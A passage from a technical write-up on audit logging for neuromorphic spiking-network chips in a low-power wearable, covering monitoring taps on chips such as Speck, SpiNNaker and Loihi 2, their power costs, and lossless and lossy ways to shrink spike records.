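Monitoring the 21-bit value has two drawbacks. It turns off monitoring for the camera and every layer, so a log can't combine the value with layer activity. The value also has no timestamp. The tutorial works out the times by counting values, but it collected 61 values in a run that should have had 60 cycles. The extra value may only come from a cycle at the edge of the run, which would not matter in a three-second demonstration, but a device that runs for months should timestamp each value on arrival, using its own clock.

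The two kits also have a fault in the connections between the last layer and the readout. Channel 1 correctly receives neuron 0, but channel 2 receives neuron 4, channel 3 receives neuron 8, and so on up to channel 15, which receives neuron 56. The tutorial works around this by spreading out the network's weights to match. A layer log will then show neuron 4 for a decision that the readout log records as class 2, and an investigator without the mapping could mistake this for a malfunction.

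### Speck: lost events, the slow clock and the power rails

The decimator described earlier, which lets through one spike in N, is part of each layer's output path. It therefore seems to thin out the spikes that reach the next layer as well as those that reach a log. A designer who turned it on to make the log smaller would be changing the network, and would have to test its accuracy again. (How much a thinned record can still establish is a statistical question for the next section.)

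When a layer is overloaded, a block at its input, which Sinabs calls a congestion balancer, drops events. Sinabs's description mentions no counter for the dropped events. The monitor bus shows what the previous layer sent, so a log could contain spikes that the overloaded layer never processed.

A bench test could at least find the input rate at which the chip's output starts to fall behind. The tutorial's network produces exactly one output spike for every input event, and none were missing at 5,000 events a second. The designer could raise the rate until spikes go missing, then program the device to record every second in which the input exceeds that rate. The limit depends on how much work each event causes, so the designer needs to repeat the test with each layer of the real network.

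On the Speck 2E, the camera's noise filter and the readout layer use the same slow clock as the leak. When the chip generates this clock from camera activity, an average over 16 cycles covers a longer time in a quiet scene than in a busy one, so the same spike count can mean a different spike rate. A bench test may not reveal this, because the tutorial uses the development kit to set the clock to a steady 20 cycles a second. In a deployed device, the arrival times of the 21-bit values would show how fast the clock was running.

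The development kit also measures the chip's power supply on five separate lines, known as rails. Sinabs' *Power Monitoring* reads each rail 100 times a second and gives these averages for an idle chip:

| Rail | Idle power |
|---|---|
| Camera, analog circuits | 740 µW |
| Logic | 255 µW |
| Memory | 71 µW |
| Camera, digital circuits | 65 µW |
| Input and output | 63 µW |

The total is 1.19 milliwatts, of which the camera uses about two thirds. Power readings don't show individual spikes, but they can reveal a camera that has lost its supply or a layer that never stops spiking. The input and output rail is also where to measure the power a tap uses. If the rail's power rises when the monitor bus is on, the increase is the power used to move the events, excluding storage. Power readings can also go missing. The example collected 2,499 of an expected 2,500 readings, and according to Sinabs,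 kits with old firmware may mark every reading with a time of zero.

### SpiNNaker: recording in pieces and counting what went wrong

SpiNNaker, built at the University of Manchester, simulates spiking networks on large numbers of ordinary Arm processors. Each chip has 128 megabytes of memory and up to 18 of these processors, and uses up to a watt. *SpiNNTools* (Rowley, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues, 2018) explains how version 4.0.0 of SpiNNaker's software records activity.

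Each processor writes its record to the memory on its own chip. Before a run, the software divides the free memory among the processors and works out how many timesteps each can record before its share is full. The whole network runs for the smallest of these numbers of timesteps, pauses while a host computer copies the records and clears the memory, and then continues. This avoids losing data, but one processor with a lot to record makes the whole machine pause more often.

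The original method copied about 2 megabits a second from most chips, so the pause to copy a full memory would last nine minutes. A faster method copies 40 megabits a second, which cuts the pause to 27 seconds. It numbers each packet so the host can request missing ones again. The software can also copy records while the network runs, but Rowley and colleagues found that the Ethernet link was usually too slow and data tended to be lost.

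A milliwatt device can't pause for half a minute and has no host, but its log can include the other kind of data SpiNNaker records, which Rowley and colleagues call provenance data. After a run, SpiNNaker's software collects the number of packets each router dropped, whether each processor kept up with its timesteps, and any other counts the program keeps, such as spikes sent. It also flags anomalies.

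SpiNNaker drops packets on purpose, as Speck does. If a packet has waited too long, the router discards it so that traffic can't come to a standstill. Software then retrieves the packet and sends it again once the way is clear. The hardware has room for only one discarded packet, so if a second is discarded before software retrieves the first, the second is lost for good. When this happens, the hardware sets a flag, the software counts it, and the user sees the count at the end of the run and knows that the results may be wrong.

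Two 16-bit counts a second, one for dropped events and one for missed deadlines, would take 1.6 microwatts in the example device. A run may last for months, and a flat battery would erase any unsaved counts, so the device has to save them as it goes along.

### Analog chips: turning a current into a spike rate

A common way to observe a current on an analog chip is with a spiking analog-to-digital converter, which works much like a neuron. A circuit copies the current, and the copy charges a capacitor. When the voltage on the capacitor crosses a threshold, the converter sends an event and empties the capacitor. The larger the current, the more often the converter sends events.

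*TEXEL* (Greatorex, Richter and colleagues, 2024) describes a research chip with 180 neurons that uses such converters. The user can choose from 49,682 currents but observe only 24 at a time, about one in 2,000. A separate 5-bit bus carries the events to a microcontroller, which calculates the current from the time between them. The chip outputs membrane potentials and analog weights as voltages for an oscilloscope or an external converter to read. A few yes-or-no signals, such as whether a synapse is in its high or low state, have their own pins.

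The log has to record which currents were chosen, because the events identify the converter and not the neuron or synapse connected to it. The log also needs calibration data, because converters can differ. When Greatorex and colleagues fed the same currents to two converters, one on each half of the chip, the converters sent events at different rates. TEXEL can connect a known current to a converter to correct for this. Weak currents produce few events, so each reading may be out of date before the next one arrives.

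Storing every converter event would take too much power. At 100 events a second and 32 bits each, a single current would use more than three times the example device's allowance. Storing a 16-bit count every second for all 24 converters would take 19 microwatts, but one-second counts are too slow for some signals. In TEXEL's demonstrations, one trace changed over about a second, and others over 100 or 10 milliseconds.

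DYNAP-SE2, a relative of Speck, has 1,024 neurons in four cores. *DYNAP-SE2* (Richter, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the chip's normal outputs leave out membrane potentials because there is no easy way to read thousands of analog values at once. For debugging, the user selects one neuron in each core and reads its membrane potential on a pin, while 64 converters monitor other internal signals.

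A programmable logic chip on the circuit board counts the converter events over fixed intervals and sends the counts to a PC. The PC's buffer holds only the latest set, so if a program reads it too late, the earlier counts are lost with no sign that they are missing. Adding a serial number to each set would reveal any missing sets. Spikes, unlike the counts, get a timestamp and wait in a queue.

DYNAP-SE2 also can't read back its own settings. The only readable copy is in the PC's software, so a log can show the settings the PC sent but not the ones the chip was using. If a setting changed on the chip after a brief voltage drop, the log would still contain the old value.

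### How observation disturbs the run

A probe can change the behavior it is supposed to record. Wang and colleagues turned off Loihi 2's spike counters whenever they measured speed, because the counters have to synchronize with the chip's processors, which slowed the network significantly. They therefore measured the network's accuracy and speed in separate runs. A newer method sends spikes straight to the host without holding up the network, but it was not generally available when they wrote.

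In a simulation this delay does little harm. Loihi 2 works in timesteps, so a longer step delays the next one but doesn't change the spikes. A device connected to a sensor can't wait, because the signal keeps coming. How much delay it can tolerate depends on how busy the network is. Without counters, the fruit-fly model needed 54 milliseconds to simulate one second of the sugar experiment, so it could have run 18 times slower and still kept up with real time. With every neuron at 40 spikes a second, it needed 5.8 seconds, which was already too slow.

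On asynchronous chips, a probe could change the spikes it records. In many asynchronous circuits, the sender holds each event until the receiver acknowledges it. If the monitor bus shared part of its path with the network, a slow receiver could delay some events and change the order in which they reach a neuron, which can affect whether it fires. This is an inference from how such circuits work, not a measurement on Speck, but it's easy to test.

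The power budget already requires a test with logging on and off. That test can reveal such changes if the designer also compares the output spikes and the delay before each decision. On a digital chip with timesteps, the spikes should match exactly. Analog chips never repeat a run exactly, so the designer needs many runs with each setting. Wang and colleagues had the same problem because their network received random input, and they solved it by comparing each neuron's average spike rate over ten runs. That comparison would detect a probe that made certain neurons more or less active, but it could miss a change in timing.

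The test also has to last long enough to include many writes and, if the device erases flash on battery power, several erases. *Robust and Efficient Enriched Representation with Intrinsic Neuronal Heterogeneity* (Golmohammadi, Luboeinski and Tetzlaff, 2024) measured energy on SpiNNaker 2 over 100 timesteps and multiplied the result to match the length of its full simulations. That is reasonable if every step takes about the same energy, but a log's energy use is much less even. At 1,000 bits a second, the example device fills a 512-byte flash page about every four seconds. With timesteps of a millisecond, a test of 100 steps would usually end without a write, and multiplying the result would give zero energy for writing.

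Removing traffic changed both speed and power in the Loihi 2 energy comparison, so it's safer to leave the same probes on all the time, including during the device's accuracy tests. A probe that turns on only after an alarm would change the device's behavior at the moment an investigator cares about most.

### From the laboratory to a wearable

Most published set-ups send their records to a PC. The table lists what would have to replace the PC in a product. The third column contains design suggestions, and nobody appears to have published a test of them in a wearable.

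| Probe | Published set-up | What a deployed device would need |
|---|---|---|
| Speck's class pins | development kit and PC | a microcontroller that wakes when the pins change |
| Speck's monitor bus | development kit and PC | a small circuit that accepts events at any time and counts or buffers them |
| Speck's power rails | current monitors and PC | its own current sensors, read perhaps once a minute |
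| TEXEL's converters | microcontroller | the same, with calibration values in the log |
| DYNAP-SE2's converters | programmable logic board and PC | low-power counters and a numbered record |
| Loihi 2's spike counters | processors on the chip, then a host | similar counters built into a smaller chip |
| SpiNNaker's recordings | a host that pauses the run | only the provenance counts |

Speck's class pins are the easiest to use because they need only four wires and no special software. The monitor bus provides much more data, but the receiving circuit has to handle peak event rates on very little power, which rules out waking an ordinary microcontroller for every event.

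### Choosing the taps in order

The designer can add taps in the order below and stop when the allowance runs out. The first taps either use little of the allowance or are indispensable, and the output of each later tap is hard to interpret without the earlier ones. The figures are for the example device.

1. **Inputs.** Tap the events as close to the sensor as possible, ideally before any preprocessing. The full stream of 25,600 bits a second is too much to save, but 100 kilobytes of on-chip memory would hold the last 31 seconds. An 8-bit count for each of the 16 channels every second takes another 6.4 microwatts and can run permanently. A broken channel shows up as a count of zero while the other channels are active. If events disappear between the sensor and the network, the counts at the two points differ by more than the preprocessing settings can explain.

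2. **Outputs.** Record each decision and, separately, each command that reaches the stimulator. Decisions take 3.2 microwatts at 64 bits each. The device should write an entry every second even when it has detected nothing, since otherwise a crashed chip and a quiet day look the same. Serial numbers expose lost entries. A detection without a matching command points to a fault after the network, and a command without a detection means that something else triggered the stimulator or that the log is incomplete.

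3. **Dropped-event counts.** One 16-bit count a second takes 0.8 microwatts. A chip without such a counter needs the substitute described for Speck, a record of each second in which the event rate exceeded the limit found on the bench. A count that stays at zero during a burst known to cause losses means that the counter isn't working. A count at its maximum of 65,535 means only that at least that many events were lost.

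4. **Layer counts.** Each layer adds another 0.8 microwatts. These counts show where activity stopped. If the first layer is busy and the second is silent, the cause could be overload, a wrong threshold or damaged weights, and the dropped-event count helps to tell these apart. Where the chip also stores neuron numbers, fewer names than spikes means that neurons have collided in a counter.

5. **Selected neurons.** A neuron that spikes ten times a second takes 320 bits a second, or 16 microwatts, so the example device can afford two after the first three taps. The output neurons and those just before them are usually the best choice, because their spikes show how close a decision was. The danger is recording the wrong neuron, through a mistake in the selection or a wiring fault like Speck's. A known test input at each start reveals it, because the spikes then appear under an unexpected number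 or not at all.

6. **Internal state.** Recording one 16-bit membrane potential every millisecond takes 0.8 milliwatts, 16 times the allowance. One reading a second would be affordable but nearly useless for a neuron that forgets most of its input within 20 milliseconds. On a digital chip, the designer can usually leave this tap out and regenerate the state later from the inputs. On an analog chip, a few slow signals may be worth the energy, together with a regular reading of a known current. If that reading drifts, the converter has changed, and an apparent change in the neuron may be nothing more than that.

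## Shrinking the spike record

The example device's spikes fill 320,000 bits a second and its audit allowance is 1,000 bits a second, so the record has to shrink by a factor of 320. Lossless compression, which lets a reader restore every spike exactly, can shrink it by a factor of about four if the chip works in steps of a millisecond. The rest of the reduction has to come from summaries, which permanently discard information, so the designer has to decide which facts about the spikes an investigator could do without.

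### The lossless limit

No lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable the data are. An outcome with probability p takes −log2(p) bits, so a rare outcome takes many bits and an expected one almost none. Each neuron in the example device spikes 10 times a second, so its probability of spiking in any one millisecond is 0.01. A spike then takes 6.64 bits and a silent millisecond 0.0145. The average is:

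entropy = 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.081 bits per neuron per millisecond

For 1,000 neurons, that is about 81,000 bits a second, or 8 bits a spike. Storing those bits would take 4 milliwatts, about 80 times the power allowance.

Finer timing raises the minimum number of bits needed per spike. When spikes are rare, each one takes about log2(1/p) + 1.44 bits, where p is the probability of a spike in one time bin. With microsecond bins, this is 18 bits per spike, so the raw 32-bit entries would shrink by less than half. Using 1-millisecond bins instead would discard timing detail from an asynchronous chip, but not from a chip that runs in 1-millisecond timesteps.

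Having neurons spike less often shrinks the record less than one might expect. *Adaptively Pruned Spiking Neural Networks for Energy-Efficient Intracortical Neural Decoding* (Rivelli, Popov and colleagues, 2025) compares spiking networks that predict a monkey's finger movements from recordings of its brain. On average, 0.1% to 2% of the neurons spiked in a timestep, so 0.01 is a realistic probability. With one-millisecond timesteps, the limit for 1,000 such neurons would be between 11,000 and 141,000 bits a second. For the record to fit the allowance, each neuron in the example device could spike only about once every 15 seconds, even with a perfect code.

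### Patterns that lower the limit

The calculation assumes that all neurons spike equally often and independently. Real networks have more structure, which a code can exploit in several ways.

Unequal rates are the simplest case. If 100 of the 1,000 neurons produce 90% of the spikes, the limit falls from 81,000 to 55,000 bits a second. Regular timing can save more. A neuron that spikes every 100 milliseconds, give or take 4, needs only about 3 bits a spike, because each spike can fall in one of only eight milliseconds. If ten neurons always spike together, one entry can record all ten.

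On a digital chip, repeating the run from its recorded inputs could in principle replace the internal record altogether. The example device's input has a limit of only about 4,600 bits a second at millisecond resolution. (The next section covers what it takes to repeat a run in this way.)

A fault is likely to disrupt these patterns, and a code that relies on them then uses more bits. If ten neurons that normally spike together start spiking at different times, the log needs ten entries instead of one. The memory therefore needs to be sized for an abnormal minute rather than an average one.

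### Lossless codes in practice

The easiest way to shrink the record is to store the time since the previous spike instead of the full time. At 10,000 spikes a second, the average gap is 100 microseconds, which a good code can store in about 8 bits, compared with 22 for the full time. With the 10-bit address, an entry shrinks from 32 bits to about 18.

On a chip with timesteps, the order of spikes within a step doesn't matter, so a log can save more space by sorting each step's spikes by address and storing only the gaps. Each neuron gets one numbered place per step. With 1,000 neurons, for example, the first step takes places 0 to 999, the second takes 1,000 to 1,999, and so on. For each spike, the log stores the number of empty places since the previous spike.

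Rice coding suits these gaps because it gives small numbers short codes and needs only simple bit operations. *Low Complexity Learning-based Lossless Event-based Compression* (Sezavar, Brites and Ascenso, 2024) uses it for data from event cameras, the kind of camera built into Speck. The encoder divides each gap by 2^k, writes the quotient as that many ones followed by a zero, and writes the remainder in k bits. With k = 6, a gap of 150 is 2 × 64 + 22, which becomes 110 followed by 010110, or nine bits.

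For the example device, this works out to 8.11 bits per spike, against a lower limit of 8.08. A more elaborate code could save almost nothing unless it exploited patterns in the activity.

Sezavar and colleagues compress camera events by dividing the picture into quarters, using one bit to mark each quarter as empty or occupied, and repeating this inside every occupied quarter until they reach single pixels. Each division produces a four-bit symbol. A small neural network uses the last ten groups of events to predict how common each of the 16 possible symbols will be, and the symbols predicted to be most common get the shortest Rice codes. In their tests, the method needed fewer bits per event than standard compressors.

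However, the predictor takes about 2,200 multiplications per group. At one group per millisecond, the example device would need 2.2 million multiplications a second for prediction, while its own network performs about a million weight additions a second. A fixed table of common symbols would avoid this work but compress the record somewhat less.

*Low-Complexity Lossless Coding of Asynchronous Event Sequences for Low-Power Chip Integration* (Schiopu and Bilcu, 2022) describes a simpler code for event cameras. It groups the events that share a timestamp and stores how many there are instead of the time. It then sorts them by position, predicts each position from the ones before, and stores the error, using fewer bits for smaller errors. Schiopu and Bilcu tested it on 82 recordings from a moving car, with 5 to 30 million events a second.

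| Compressor | Ratio, events in original order | Ratio, events grouped by timestamp | Bits per event when grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZLIB | 2.21 | 3.22 | 20.3 |
| LZMA | 3.51 | 3.92 | 16.8 |
| Bzip2 | 2.11 | 4.14 | 15.9 |
| Schiopu and Bilcu's code | – | 4.3 | 14.8 |

Grouping alone almost doubled the compression ratio for Bzip2, a general-purpose compressor, but it worked so well because many events shared each microsecond. The code uses one bit for every timestamp without an event, so with microsecond timestamps the example device would produce about a million bits a second, three times as much as its raw record. Using millisecond timestamps avoids this problem.

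The ratios also depend on the size of the raw event, so bits per event are a safer basis for comparison. Schiopu and Bilcu started from 64 bits. A newer file format uses 96, according to *Lossy Event Compression based on Image-derived Quad Trees and Poisson Disk Sampling* (2020), and against that baseline the same 14.8 bits would give a ratio of 6.5. OpenMV's documentation, *Multispectral Event Camera*, describes a small camera module that can send an event as six 16-bit numbers or as the sensor's own packed 32-bit word, which is a third of the size without any compression.

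The best compression method also varies with the scene. *Flow-Based Visual Stream Compression for Event Cameras* (2024) describes an earlier comparison in which LZMA compressed best with a stationary sensor and spike coding did best with a moving one. The researchers who ran it recommended a third compressor, Brotli, as the best compromise between compression and complexity. Adhuran, Khan and Martini (2024) report in *Lossless Encoding of Time-Aggregated Neuromorphic Vision Sensor Data Based on Point-Cloud Compression* that spike coding reached compression ratios of only 2 to 3 on driving data.

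No one has measured how much energy these camera codes use on a milliwatt chip. Schiopu and Bilcu ran theirs on an ordinary computer, where unoptimised software took 11 microseconds per event. The example device has less than 0.7 microseconds of processor time per spike, so it would need a dedicated circuit, and Rice coding is simple enough to implement in one.

Lossless coding still doesn't make a continuous record practical, but it lets the ring buffer cover more time. The 100 kilobytes of on-chip memory that held 2.5 seconds of raw spikes would hold almost 10 seconds of Rice-coded ones. Saving the full buffer after an alarm would use 40 millijoules whether the spikes are raw or coded, about 13 minutes of the energy allowance. Because the codes vary in length, a reader who starts in the middle of a code can't decode what follows. Schiopu and Bilcu solve this by dividing the record into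 packages and storing the length of each, which enlarged their files by less than 0.4% even with packages of 100 microseconds.

### Counts per layer and per neuron

JPEG XE, a planned standard for event cameras, also starts with lossless coding and leaves lossy coding for a second phase, according to *Deep Learning-based Event Data Coding* (2025). The paper gives medical imaging as a case where every bit may matter. A medical wearable would have a similar reason to keep its full spike record, but it would not have enough power to do so.

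The lossy summary that uses the least power is a spike count per layer. Recording four 16-bit counts each second produces 64 bits per second and uses 3.2 microwatts. The counts don't show which neurons fired or when they fired within the second.

If the example device has four equal layers, each produces about 2,500 spikes a second. If the neurons fire independently, that count would normally vary by about 50. A silent or runaway layer is obvious at once, but a single neuron stuck at 100 spikes a second adds only 90 to the one-second count. Over a minute, the same neuron adds 5,400 spikes against a normal variation of about 390, which stands out unless the wearer's activity changes the count by as much.

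Counts per neuron show which neuron is at fault. Each neuron in the example device spikes about 600 times a minute, and a 12-bit counter holds up to 4,095. Storing 1,000 of these counts once a minute takes 200 bits a second, or 10 microwatts. Updating the counters in on-chip memory adds roughly a quarter of a microwatt. A full counter should stay at its maximum, because restarting from zero would make a runaway neuron look quiet.

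One-minute counts can hide short bursts, however. If a neuron fired 100 times in one second and at its normal rate for the rest of the minute, the log would show about 690 spikes but not which second contained the burst. Shorter intervals preserve more of the timing but make the log larger. The table gives the limit of lossless compression for the counts, assuming that the neurons spike at random.

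| Interval for each count | Limit for all 1,000 neurons | Compared with the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 81,000 bits/s | 81 times |
| 50 ms | 27,000 bits/s | 27 times |
| 1 second | 3,700 bits/s | 3.7 times |
| 5 seconds | 970 bits/s | about equal |
| 1 minute | 110 bits/s | a ninth |

Opposite kinds of event need separate counters. OpenMV's software draws events as a picture, raising a pixel's value by a fixed step when the scene brightens and lowering it by the same step when it darkens. A pixel that brightens and then darkens returns to its starting value, as if nothing had happened. Adhuran and colleagues avoid this by counting brightening and darkening events separately for each pixel and interval. The word "lossless" in their title refers to the compression of these counts, and the exact event times are lost before compression begins. Their method compressed better than earlier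 ones only for intervals longer than 5 milliseconds.

Storing only "spike" or "no spike" for a long interval is worse than counting, because it also loses the number of spikes. A bin length that is harmless in a quiet network can do a lot of damage in a busy one. *Braille letter reading*, a benchmark for neuromorphic hardware, converted signals into events and sorted them into time bins. At the most sensitive setting, 5-millisecond bins reduced the average number of events from 87.6 to 58.1, and the mean squared error of the reconstructed signal rose from 0 to 39.5. At a setting that produced only 10.5 events on average, 3-millisecond bins lost no events, and the error rose only from 3.7 to 4.1.

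### What brain implants send

Wireless brain implants are the closest tested case, because they also have to send spike data on very little power. Their power is limited because heat can irreparably damage brain tissue. Savolainen explains in *Hardware-efficient data compression in wireless intracortical brain-machine interfaces* that sending data from the growing number of recording channels now takes more power than is safe.

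Many implants send spike counts. *Design and testing of a 96-channel neural interface module* explains that an implant can detect a spike when the voltage on an electrode crosses a threshold, and count the crossings at regular intervals. These counts are enough to predict movement, even though the implants skip spike sorting, which works out which of several nearby neurons produced each spike. In earlier tests by the paper's team, sorting changed the accuracy of predictions by only 5% on average.

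In *Hardware-Efficient Compression of Neural Multi-Unit Activity*, Savolainen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compressed such counts with Huffman codes, which give common values short codes and rare values long ones. In the example device, a neuron that spikes at random, averaging 10 times a second, is silent in 61% of 50-millisecond windows, spikes once in 30%, and spikes more than once in 9%. The codes could be 0 for no spike, 10 for one, 110 for two, and 111 for three or more. These codes average 1.48 bits per count, or about 30 bits a second per neuron.

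The team used machine learning to choose a set of fixed Huffman codes and implemented the resulting designs on reconfigurable chips, whose circuits the user can rearrange. The best design counted threshold crossings every 50 milliseconds and looked up the code for each count in a table. It used 246 logic cells and 4 kilobits of memory for up to 512 channels.

| Per channel | Standard spike data | Compressed counts |
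|---|---|---|
| Data rate | 1,000 bits/s | about 27 bits/s |
| Power to send it, at an assumed 20 nJ per bit | 20 µW | 0.54 µW |
| Power to process it | – | 0.96 µW |

The last figure comes from Savolainen (2022), *Data and Results from "Hardware-Efficient Compression of Neural Multi-Unit Activity"*. According to the original paper, compression and transmission together use 1.37 to 1.52 microwatts per channel. Across three datasets, using the compressed counts reduced the accuracy of movement predictions by less than 1% from its peak.

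The result is encouraging for implants, but logging would still take too much power on the example device. For 1,000 neurons at 27 bits a second, storage would take 1.35 milliwatts and compression another 0.96, together more than 40 times the allowance. A purpose-built circuit would probably use less power than reconfigurable hardware, but storage alone would still far exceed the allowance.

An investigation would also need more from the data than the accuracy test does. The test shows that a decoder can still predict movement, which depends mainly on how often neurons fire. *A framework for compressive on chip action potential recording* reports a more extreme tradeoff, compressing recordings from a macaque's retina by a factor of 1,098 while preserving 90% of the spikes. An investigator who wanted to know whether a particular neuron fired before an accident might need a spike that was among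 the 10% lost.

With fixed codes, the record grows if the activity no longer resembles the data used to choose the codes, because values that were rare become common. This matters more for a log than for an implant. In *Lossless compression of intracortical extracellular neural recordings using non-adaptive huffman encoding*, Savolainen and Constandinou also tried capping the code length to avoid codes that fit their training data too closely. The same cap would limit the size of a log during a fault.

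### Keeping one spike in N

Instead of counting spikes, a log can keep one in every N, as Speck's decimator does. At 32 bits per spike, the allowance covers one spike in 320. The decimator offers only powers of two, so the closest setting within the allowance is one in 512, which uses 625 bits a second.

Each spike in such a log stands for exactly 512, so the total count for the network is accurate to within 512 spikes. The log is much less precise for individual neurons. A neuron that spikes 10 times a second appears in the log about once every 51 seconds, and there is a 31% chance that it doesn't appear in a given minute. An investigator can conclude with 95% confidence that it has stopped only after it has been missing from the log for about two and a half minutes. After an hour, the log holds about 70 of its spikes, enough to estimate its rate to within roughly 12%.

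These estimates assume that the spikes arrive in no fixed pattern. Suppose two neurons fire alternately, A, B, A, B, and nothing else fires. If N is even, as it is in all of Speck's settings, every spike in the log comes from the same neuron, and the other appears dead. A network driven by a regular rhythm, such as a heartbeat, could come close to this.

Selecting events by their position in a burst is sometimes better than counting to N. A moving edge makes each pixel of an event camera fire several times, and OpenMV's camera sensor can keep only the first or only the second event of each burst. Keeping the first preserves the exact time the burst began. A second event indicates that the first was probably not noise, but keeping only second events discards all isolated events. For a log, such a filter should act only on a copy of the events.

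### Random sampling

Random sampling avoids the trouble with rhythms. The log keeps each spike with a probability of 1 in 320, and an investigator multiplies the counts by 320 to get the network's total over a minute to within about 2%. The method needs a source of random numbers, and the log has to include the sampling rate.

*Lossy Event Compression based on Image-derived Quad Trees and Poisson Disk Sampling* samples event-camera data more selectively, using ordinary camera images to guide which events to keep. Few milliwatt devices have a second camera to supply those images.

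Sampling short windows of time works better than sampling individual spikes. The log could record every spike in one randomly timed 10-millisecond window each second. Each window would contain about 100 spikes, which would take 810 bits with Rice coding. The log would contain 1% of all spikes, three times as many as random sampling of 32-bit entries, and would preserve their relative timing within each window. It would give a good picture of the network's typical activity, but the chance that it includes any given millisecond is only 1 in 100, so a single missed detection will usually fall outside the recorded windows.

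### The Count-Min sketch

A Count-Min sketch estimates each neuron's spike count using fewer counters than neurons. It is a table with d rows of w counters. Each row has a different hash function, a fixed rule that scatters neuron addresses across that row's counters. When a neuron spikes, its counter in each row goes up by one. Other neurons share these counters, so each value may be higher than the neuron's true count but never lower, and the smallest of the d values is the best estimate.

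To keep the error below a fraction ε of all spikes with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the table needs:

w = e / ε and d = ln(1/δ), both rounded up

Keeping the error to at most 1% with 99% probability requires 272 counters in each of 5 rows. At 16 bits each, the counters take up 21,760 bits, which averages 363 bits a second if the device stores them once a minute.

The sketch is a poor choice for the example device. Exact 12-bit counters for all 1,000 neurons take only 12,000 bits. An error of 1% of all the spikes in a minute is 6,000 spikes, ten times the number from an average neuron, so the sketch could identify a neuron that spiked every millisecond but not one that had stopped spiking. Like exact counts, it also loses the timing of spikes within the minute.

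Sketches become useful when there are many more addresses than counters. Speck's camera has 32,768 pixel addresses, and an exact 12-bit counter for each would take 49 kilobytes of memory. The same sketch fits in less than 3 kilobytes and could find a few pixels that fire constantly.

### Exception records

A device can also count spikes continuously and store a count only when it leaves its expected range. This resembles send-on-delta encoding, which *Signal-to-event encoding parameter selection for multiple event classification with spiking neural networks* describes as capturing a signal only when it changes significantly.

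Suppose each exception record uses 48 bits for the neuron's address, its count and the time. If an average neuron spikes at random 600 times a minute, its count per minute has a standard deviation of about 25. A normal range of 75 on either side of the average would produce about 3,900 false exceptions a day across 1,000 neurons, or only about 2 bits a second. Real neurons vary more because they respond to what the wearer is doing, so the ranges should be based on recordings of normal use.

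The record grows quickly when many counts leave their ranges at once. If the wearer started running and all 1,000 counts did so, the exceptions would take up 48,000 bits in a minute, four times as much as a full table of counts. The device should store the full table instead when there are more than 250 exceptions in a minute.

Exception records leave out everything that happens inside the expected range, including slow changes. A neuron could drift from 540 spikes a minute to 660 over a year without producing an entry. Comparing each count with the last stored value, as send-on-delta does, would catch this drift. The device should still store a full table occasionally to show that the monitor is working. The log should also include the expected ranges, because without them nobody can tell which counts a missing entry rules out.

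### Hashes of the spike stream

A cryptographic hash turns a stream of any length into a short code, usually of 256 bits. Changing a single spike produces an unrelated code. One hash a minute takes just over 4 bits a second, and an investigator can use it to confirm that a replay produced exactly the same spikes. But the hash alone doesn't show whether the minute was busy or silent, and a mismatch doesn't show whether one spike differed or all of them.

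Adding a shorter 32-bit hash every second would at least show the second in which a replay first went wrong. Two different streams would match by accident only about once in 4 billion cases, but someone could forge a match by trying about that many variants. The full hash recorded each minute guards against such forgery.

The device has to process every spike to calculate a hash, however small the hash is. Doing this in software would probably use most of the allowance or exceed it, so the chip needs a hash circuit. The designer also has to fix the order in which spikes from the same timestep enter the hash, or two identical runs could produce different hashes. Hashes can't confirm a replay on analog chips, because those chips never repeat a run exactly.

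### When only the order differs

Suppose neurons A and B in the example device respond to a pattern that moves across the sensor. A fires 2 milliseconds before B when the pattern moves forwards, and 2 milliseconds after B when it moves backwards. Either way, the pair fires ten times a second, so the spike counts are the same and only the order shows the direction. The device stimulates the wearer as if the pattern had moved forwards, and an investigator wants to know whether the pattern did.

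| Record | Can it show the direction? |
|---|---|
| Every spike, in 1 ms steps | yes |
| Counts per layer | no |
| Counts per neuron, over 50 ms or a minute | no |
| One spike in 512 | no; it never keeps both spikes of a pair |
| One random spike in 320 | hardly; it keeps both about once in three hours |
| A random 10 ms every second | yes, for the usual direction; it captures a pair about every 12 seconds |
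| Count-Min sketch | no; every counter is identical |
| Exception records | no; neither count leaves its range |
| Hash | only if a replay can regenerate the spikes |

Logging one spike in every 512 fails because the whole network produces only about 20 spikes in 2 milliseconds, far fewer than the 511 that the log drops after each one it keeps. Logging only the first spike of each burst would work, as long as the filter treats each neuron separately and the log stores precise times.

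The compressed implant counts also fail, even though compression worsened movement predictions by less than 1%. Designers preserve relative timing where implants need it. Holst Centre describes an implant chip that compresses recordings from 384 channels more than tenfold with less than 10 microseconds of timing variation, and calls this precision essential for tracking how neurons fire in relation to one another. The chip used 0.1 microwatts per channel.

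For a few pairs known in advance, a purpose-built summary needs almost no power. When A fires, a 5-millisecond timer starts. If B fires before the timer runs out, the device adds one to a counter for "A before B". A second timer and counter track the opposite order. Two 8-bit counts a second take 0.8 microwatts. In the example, one counter would reach about 10 each second and the other would stay near zero. If A and B fired at random, both counters would average about 0.5 a second, so a real signal is easy to recognise.

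The designer could also log a later neuron. If the order of A and B affects the decision, some later neuron must respond differently to the two orders, and an ordinary count of its spikes would show which direction the network detected. But if that direction was wrong, the designer would still need the pair counters to tell whether A and B fired in the wrong order or the later neuron responded incorrectly.

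### Choosing a summary by its question

The designer should start with the question an investigator will need to answer, and write down two histories the investigator would have to tell apart, such as a forward and a backward movement. A summary that is the same for both histories is useless for that question, however accurate it is in other ways. Of the summaries that differ between the two, the best choice is the one that uses the least power.

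General quality measures can help narrow the choice of compression settings. In *Lossy Event Compression* (2026), distortion measures for compressed event-camera data reliably predicted how much performance on a vision task would drop. Developers can therefore compare settings without rerunning the task for each one, but a measure that predicts performance on one task well may still miss differences that matter to an investigator.

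| Question | Summary | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Did a layer fall silent or run out of control? | counts per layer | 64 |
| Did a neuron die or get stuck? | counts per neuron, each minute | 200 |
| When did a neuron's activity become abnormal? | exception records | about 2 in normal use |
| In what order do these two neurons fire? | pair counters | 16 |
| How does activity usually unfold in time? | random 10 ms windows | 810 |
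| Did a replay produce the same spikes? | hashes each second and minute | 36 |
| Which neurons fired just before the alarm? | Rice-coded ring buffer, saved after an alarm | none until then |

The example device's power budget is too small for all of these. Counts per layer and per neuron, one set of pair counters and the hashes together take 316 bits a second, or about 16 microwatts. The input counts, decisions and dropped-event counts from the previous section take another 10 microwatts. That leaves about 24 microwatts for the circuits that calculate the summaries, for saving the ring buffer after an alarm, and for any record of the inputs detailed enough to repeat a run.

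## Recording inputs and actions so that a run can be repeated

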